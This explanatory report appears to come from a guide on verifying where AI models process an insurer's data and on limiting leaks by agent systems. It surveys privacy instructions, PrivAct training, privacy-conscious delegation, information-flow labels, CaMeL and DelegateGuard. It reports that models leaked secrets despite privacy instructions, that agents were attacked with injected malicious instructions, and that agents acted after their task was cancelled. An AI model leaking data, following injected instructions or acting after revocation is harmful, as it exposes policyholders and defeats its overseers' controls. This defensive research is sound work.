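Testers can measure network delay to check a server's location without relying on the provider's honesty. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip takes at least one millisecond for every 100 kilometres of distance. If a server answers a tester in Frankfurt within 20 milliseconds, it is at most 2,000 kilometres away. A slow answer doesn't show that the server is far away, because a nearby server may be busy.

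The server answering the tester may not be the one running the model. A computer in Frankfurt can reply at once and forward the prompt to Virginia, about 6,500 kilometres away. Looking up the server's internet address also locates only the computer that replies. So the tester has to time an answer that only the model could give, but a model often needs hundreds of milliseconds to start writing.

The round trip from Frankfurt to Virginia adds at least 65 milliseconds, and in practice perhaps 90. If normal response times have a standard deviation of 300 milliseconds, the insurer would need to time about 175 requests before a suspected change and 175 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the extra 90. But queues in a busy data centre can easily add as much, and flex routing operates at those same busy times. The test can therefore show that responses have slowed, but not whether the cause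 is a crowded server in Frankfurt or routing to Virginia.

Delay tests work better for stored files. In *Geolocation of Data in the Cloud* (2013), Gondree and Peterson combined delay measurements with a way to prove that a server holds a particular file. The tester asks for evidence that depends on randomly chosen parts of the file, and a distant server can't supply it in time. A timely answer shows that a copy is nearby, but there could be others abroad.

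Brass and Aarne, in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), propose locating the processor itself by timing its replies, mainly to enforce export controls. Trusted servers at known places would send the chip a random number and measure how long it took to return a signed reply. Since the signing key is inside the chip, a computer in Frankfurt could not answer for a chip in Virginia. Combined with hardware attestation that tied the insurer's request to that chip, this would be good evidence of where the model ran. It wouldn't show whether the software had copied the prompt elsewhere, and the insurer probably can't buy such a service today.

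For its most sensitive files, the insurer could run an open-weight model on its own machines in Germany and block their connections to outside networks. It would have to maintain the machines and use a model some months behind the best ones, but it could check in person where the files are processed.

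## Can limits on data be built into the agent system itself?

An insurer that runs a model on its own machines knows where the model reads a file, but not what the agent will write afterwards. The agent may still put the surgeon's diagnosis into a message to the clinic, and gateways and detectors can act only after the message is written. Developers have tried to act earlier by instructing the agent, training it, having a trusted model rewrite its requests, or attaching labels to the data. Instructions give the weakest assurance and labels the strongest, though labels are also the hardest to work with.

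### Telling the agent to keep a secret

The cheapest limit is a sentence in the agent's instructions. Reid and colleagues cite a leakage rate of roughly 40% when models summarise meetings with several participants, even with explicit instructions to protect privacy. That matches a result that Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues (2023) published in *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?*

The test used 20 invented meeting transcripts. In each one, three people discuss a secret about a colleague, such as a health problem or a surprise party, and make clear that the colleague mustn't know. They also mention something everyone needs to know, such as a deadline. The colleague then joins the meeting, and the model has to write a summary for everybody. GPT-4 revealed the secret in 39% of its summaries and ChatGPT in 57%, although both had instructions to preserve privacy. When GPT-4 made ten attempts per meeting,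 it revealed the secret at least once in 80% of the meetings.

An older model, InstructGPT, leaked in only 9% of summaries, but it left out the information everyone needed in 64%. Asking GPT-4 and ChatGPT to reason step by step didn't help either. In a related test, the researchers read the reasoning behind ChatGPT's leaks and found that it mentioned the importance of privacy in about half the cases.

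These models are all more than three years old. Newer ones do much better, but Claude Fable 5.1 still passed along 11.4% of unneeded facts in PiSAs when given a strong privacy instruction. The insurer should include such an instruction, because it takes almost no effort to add, but shouldn't rely on it.

AI companies also publish general rules for their models' behaviour. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" that determines which instruction applies when OpenAI, the developer and the user disagree. It also states that a model should control its effects on the outside world when it fills in details for itself. If the insurer, as developer, instructs the agent to keep surgeons' reports with one provider, that instruction takes priority over a request from a claims handler, as user, to get a second opinion from another company's model.

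Anthropic says its constitution for Claude offers advice on difficult trade-offs, including the protection of sensitive information. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI presents its document as a guarantee. *Claude's Constitution* acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match it, and OpenAI (2025) discusses how to limit the damage when a model makes mistakes. A model also can't learn from general principles which providers the insurer has approved. The insurer has to supply that list, and software outside the model has to enforce it.

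### Training the agent to be discreet

Training can make a model more discreet without a reminder in every prompt. *PrivAct* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a chain of three agents, in which one drafts a message, another criticises the draft and a third revises it. Each agent produces four versions of its work for every version it receives, so one task yields 64 final messages (4 × 4 × 4). A judge model scores each final message, and each draft or criticism gets the average score of the final messages that came from it. The researchers trained the critic and the reviser to prefer high-scoring versions.

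Let *L* be the share of secrets a message reveals and *H* its helpfulness, both between 0 and 1. In one version of the scoring rule, a message that reveals nothing scores 0.3 + 0.7*H*², while a message that reveals anything scores −(√*L* + *H*²), but never less than −1, so the model can't raise its score by leaking a little in order to be more helpful. A helpful message (*H* = 0.9) scores about 0.87 if it leaks nothing and −1 if it reveals one secret out of four. A useless message (*H* = 0) with the same leak scores −0.5.

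The researchers tested the trained models on 99 cases from PrivacyLens, a benchmark in which agents write emails and messages using sensitive background information. These are the results for Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model:

| Method | Messages that leaked | Cases with a leak in at least one of ten attempts | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 20.0% | 57.6% | 0.838 |
| Privacy instruction | 17.3% | 49.5% | 0.832 |
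| Separate agents that check for private facts | 23.7% | 64.6% | 0.869 |
| PrivAct | 11.4% | 46.5% | 0.863 |

The paper's headline result is a 12.32 percentage point reduction in leakage relative to the separate checking agents, which did worse than no protection. Relative to the unprotected model, the reduction was 8.6 points, and it was smaller for the other three models. Llama 3.1 8B's leakage fell from 9.7% to 6.3% at best, and rose to 12.1% under the training setting that made the model most helpful.

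Some of the improvement carried over to other tasks. On Mireshghallah and colleagues' meeting summaries, Mistral's error rate, which includes both leaks and omissions, fell from 95% to between 68% and 80%, depending on which trained agent was used.

Training probably helps, and it doesn't have to make the agent less useful. But a claims agent repeats similar jobs all day, so the ten-attempt results are more relevant, and in those PrivAct still leaked in nearly half the cases. The method also requires access to a model's weights. The insurer could use it on an open-weight model that extracts billing codes, but with Claude or GPT it would have to rely on the developer's training.

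### Rewriting the request before it leaves

A model on the insurer's own machines can ask a stronger outside model for help without sending it the whole file. *PAPILLON* (Li, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) calls this "privacy-conscious delegation". The local model rewrites the user's request without the private details. The outside model answers the rewritten request, and the local model combines that answer with the original request to produce the final text.

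Li and colleagues tested their system on 237 real requests to ChatGPT that contained personal details, such as job applications and quoted emails. They measured quality as the share of answers that a judge model rated at least as good as the original ChatGPT or GPT-4 answer, and leakage as the share of private details that reached the remote model. With Llama 3.1 8B as the local model and GPT-4o mini as the remote one, quality was 85.5% and leakage 7.5%. Blanking out the private details instead reduced leakage to zero, but quality fell to 77.2%, compared with 88.2% when the full text was sent.

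PAPILLON looks less impressive when compared with the local model working alone, which scored 81.5% and sent nothing to anyone. PAPILLON gained four points, or nine or ten answers out of 237, but exposed 7.5% of the private details. The judge agreed with human raters only about two thirds of the time, so a gap that small may not be real. Local models have also improved a great deal since 2024. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) suggests that the local model could call the remote one for only some requests.

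The rewritten requests sometimes did not match what the user wanted. In one case the user wanted an email rewritten, but the local model sent the remote model a question about cheap transport. Even a careful rewrite can fail if the answer depends on a private detail.

*Privacy-R1* (Hui, Dong and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes between private details that can be replaced and those the task needs. If the insurer asks whether a follow-up scan is medically justified, the remote model needs the type of operation, the date and the symptoms, but not the policyholder's name or policy number.

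Privacy-R1 splits a request into sentences, and a small trained router sends each one to the local or the remote model. The local model then assembles the final answer. During training, the router earns

TaskGain − 5 × Leakage²,

where TaskGain is 1 if the answer is good enough and 0 otherwise, and Leakage is the share of private details exposed. Exposing a quarter of them costs about 0.31, which is worth paying for a good answer. Exposing more than about 45% costs more than 1 and is never worth it. Nobody gives the router a list of necessary details. It learns from these rewards which sentences are worth sending.

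Hui and colleagues tested both systems on PAPILLON's requests and on medical dialogues into which GPT-5 had inserted invented names, hospitals, dates and record numbers. The local and remote models were the same as before:

| Method | General requests: quality | General requests: leakage | Medical dialogues: quality | Medical dialogues: leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote model gets the full text | 88.2% | 100% | 91.5% | 100% |
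| Private details blanked out | 77.2% | 0% | 72.3% | 0% |
| PAPILLON | 85.5% | 7.5% | 82.0% | 9.2% |
| Privacy-R1 | 86.1% | 4.5% | 89.5% | 5.1% |

The two systems perform similarly on general requests, but Privacy-R1 is clearly better on both measures for medical dialogues, which contain more private details. An operator can make it stricter by raising the penalty for leakage. With another local model, Qwen2 7B, raising the penalty from 5 to 20 cut leakage from 12.0% to 1.2% but lowered quality from 88.4% to 79.2%. Squaring the leakage in the formula also reduced the share of requests that exposed more than four fifths of their private details, from 16.2% with a linear penalty to 1.1%.

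These leakage scores are of limited use to a health insurer because the inserted details were mostly identifiers, so a symptom or diagnosis could go to the remote model without affecting the score. The details a medical question needs are often the most sensitive, and Privacy-R1 may send them on purpose. Hui and colleagues describe it as a way to reduce risk and advise against using it where someone needs a complete guarantee.

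Ordinary software can handle replaceable details more reliably than a model can. Reid and colleagues describe a design in which agents work only with placeholders, and a trusted program checks whether an agent may output each real value before filling it in. The insurer could have a model draft a letter to "NAME" about claim "NUMBER" and fill in the real values afterwards, so the model would never receive them. This works well for policy numbers and names in known fields, but not for a diagnosis in a surgeon's free text, which has no field to replace.

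### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control labels each piece of data and lets it move only to places that its label permits. Lahjouji and Colaco recommend it to anyone who can adopt only one advanced privacy mechanism. It is the only one in their survey that covers both harmless facts that become sensitive in combination and secrets that someone could infer over several sessions.

The theory comes from Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). Denning arranges labels from less to more restrictive and lets information flow only to a place whose label is at least as restrictive. When a program combines two inputs, the result gets their "join", the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. In a lattice, any two labels have exactly one join, so software can always work out a result's label without asking anyone.

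A label can simply be the set of parties who may receive the data. If *A*(*x*) is that set for document *x*, then text written after reading documents *x*₁ to *x*ₙ may go only to

*A*(*x*₁) ∩ *A*(*x*₂) ∩ … ∩ *A*(*x*ₙ),

the parties that appear in every set. At the insurer, the label of the agent's context would change like this during one claim:

| The agent opens | Permitted recipients of the document | Permitted recipients of whatever the agent writes next |
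|---|---|---|
| Blank booking form | Main provider, Copilot, clinic, translation service | All four |
| Policyholder's name and address | Main provider, Copilot, clinic | Main provider, Copilot, clinic |
| Surgeon's report | Main provider, Copilot | Main provider, Copilot |
| Psychiatric record | Main provider | Main provider |

Once the agent has opened the surgeon's report, it can no longer write to the clinic, regardless of the message's wording. A label depends on what the agent read, so the restriction still applies if the agent rewords, summarises or translates the psychiatric record, even where a detector would miss the paraphrase.

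Labels also cover information that a message conveys indirectly. If a booking is marked "urgent" because the policyholder has had cancer, that word depends on the medical history, so Denning's model gives it the history's label. Schneider's theorem shows that such influence can't be detected by watching single runs, so labels enforce a stricter rule that treats every possible influence as a real one.

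### Why everything soon becomes restricted

That caution can restrict harmless messages. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of its context a language model used to write a sentence, so the software has to assume that it used everything. If an agent opens the surgeon's report and then writes "Is Tuesday free?", the software treats that question as restricted.

Long tasks make this worse. Suppose 5% of the insurer's documents may not go to any outside party, and an agent opens 20 documents chosen at random. Its context will still be unrestricted at the end in about 36% of tasks (0.95²⁰). In the other 64%, the agent will by the end be unable to send any outside message, however harmless. If agents also share a memory, one restricted note can restrict every agent that reads it.

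Delegation can help, because a subagent that reads only the booking form and the calendar starts with a clean context. But its instructions are data too, so they carry the label of the surgeon's report if the orchestrator has already read it. Either the orchestrator has to start the subagent before opening the report, or ordinary software has to start it.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, takes this idea further. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task. Another model, which can't use tools, reads the documents and extracts the values the program needs. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks the rules before every tool call. Reid and colleagues recommend the same approach, which they call "plan-as-code".

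With this design, each value has its own label. The program for the scan might read the calendar, find the type of scan in the surgeon's report, and try to send both to the clinic. The appointment dates can be sent because they keep the calendar's label, and only the type of scan is restricted, because it comes from the report. CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, compared with 84% for a system without the protection. The design suits predictable jobs such as booking a scan. It works poorly for an investigation in which each document determines what the agent should look for next, because the planning model has to write its program without reading the documents.

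### Permissions that shrink with each hand-off

A label limits where data may go, but it doesn't record who is sending it or for what job. Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, add those limits with a reference monitor, like the one Anderson proposed, that sits outside the language model. Each agent holds a grant

*G* = ⟨*h*, *p*, *L*, *O*, *S*, *d*, *r*⟩.

Here *h* is the agent that holds the grant, *p* its purpose, *L* the labels of data it may carry, *O* the operations it may perform and *S* the destinations it may send to. The number *d* is how many further layers of delegation it may create, and *r* records whether someone has revoked the grant. The monitor allows an action only if the agent that holds the grant requests it for a permitted purpose, and the operation, labels and destination are all in the grant.

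An agent can give a subagent a grant only if the purpose is the same or narrower, *L*, *O* and *S* contain nothing the agent's own grant lacks, and *d* is smaller. For the invoice, the orchestrator could create a grant that covers invoice data, allows reading and extraction, and lets the subagent reply only to the orchestrator. The subagent then couldn't write to the clinic, even though the orchestrator can. With *d* = 0, it also couldn't delegate further.

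Revoking a grant also revokes every grant below it. If the policyholder withdraws the claim and the insurer revokes the orchestrator's grant, the subagents' grants stop working too. Many agent systems keep jobs in a queue, so without this rule a subagent could start an hour later and send data for a withdrawn claim.

Tran-Truong and colleagues tested five kinds of office work, from sorting email to reviewing code, with malicious instructions in the material the agents read. They ran the jobs under five controls and repeated them without an attack to see whether the agents could still finish:

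| Control | Attacked runs that leaked | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 100% |
| Allowlist of destinations | 20% | 100% |
| Labels and permitted destinations | 20% | 100% |
| Block every message containing the secret | 0% | 20% |
| DelegateGuard | 20% | 100% |

On these figures, DelegateGuard is no better than a simple allowlist. But in ten other tests, an agent tried either to act after its task had been cancelled or to send the wrong data to a permitted destination, and DelegateGuard blocked all ten actions while the allowlist blocked none. Blocking every message that contained the secret prevented all the leaks but also stopped most of the legitimate work, because the recipient often needed it.

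In another test, agents running the small model Qwen2.5 7B held longer conversations and could try again after a refusal. DelegateGuard cut leaks from 38 of 45 attacked runs to nine, and the agents completed all 45 ordinary tasks. All nine leaks happened in code review, where the agent had permission to post a comment that outsiders could read.

The paper proves that such leaks are unavoidable for any monitor that ignores a message's contents. If the monitor permits a harmless message, it must also permit one that contains a secret but has the same sender, purpose, label and destination. Finer labels reduce the problem. If the insurer lets "health data" go to the clinic so that the agent can name the type of scan, the surgeon's whole report can go too. A separate label for the type of scan would prevent that, provided the label is accurate. DelegateGuard's prototype assumes that labels stay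 attached when an agent transforms data, so it needs something like CaMeL's interpreter to ensure that they do.

The system also enforces permissions that were granted by mistake. When the researchers added one unnecessary outside destination to the original grant, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded. Some grants that were too narrow, such as those missing permission to transmit, blocked all 45 legitimate tasks. Each check takes only a microsecond or two, so the main burden is writing the grants. The insurer could write one template for each type of job and have a second person review every outside destination.

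### Deliberate releases

Strict labels would prevent the insurer from booking the scan, because the type of scan comes from the surgeon's report. Someone would have to authorise an exception, which security researchers call declassification. Whoever authorises it has to decide whether this recipient needs this information, which is the question the labels were supposed to settle.

If the claims agent can decide for itself what to release, the insurer is relying on the model's discretion again, and a mistaken release removes the label's protection. A detector could decide instead, but detectors raise false alarms and miss cases. The safest releases are narrow ones that people approve in advance and ordinary software carries out, such as one value from the fixed list of 16 scan types.

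Free text is harder to control than fixed fields. Suppose 500 of the 5,000 daily messages to outside organisations need a sentence or two from a medical file. At two minutes each, checking them would take almost 17 hours, or about a day's work for two people. The insurer can afford to pay for that, but reviewers who approve nearly everything may stop reading carefully. The insurer should replace recurring free-text releases with fixed fields. It should also log each release with the name of the person or rule that allowed it, because the software's guarantee depends on somebody's judgement at these points.

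### Where the labels stop

Like Anderson's monitor, the software behind these guarantees has to check every movement of the data. For Tran-Truong and colleagues, that includes every tool call, message, memory write and new subagent. The insurer can arrange this for its claims agent. It can also call a model at its main provider and put the request's label on the answer. The software can't control what the provider does with its own copy of the request, so the contract has to cover that.

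The clinic's scheduling agent is outside the system. The insurer can attach what Lahjouji and Colaco call a "sticky policy", a set of conditions that travels with the data across organisations. But the conditions have no technical effect if the clinic's software doesn't read or follow them. Encryption can delay access until the clinic accepts the conditions, but once the data is decrypted, the clinic's software can copy it.

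When the message reaches such an agent, the insurer loses several guarantees. The clinic's agent can drop the label when it summarises the data, use the data for another purpose, send it to a destination the insurer would have refused, or delegate the work through any number of further agents. The insurer can't enforce revocation there either. If the policyholder withdraws the claim after the request has gone out, the insurer can stop its own subagents immediately, but it can only ask the clinic to cancel the appointment and delete the data.
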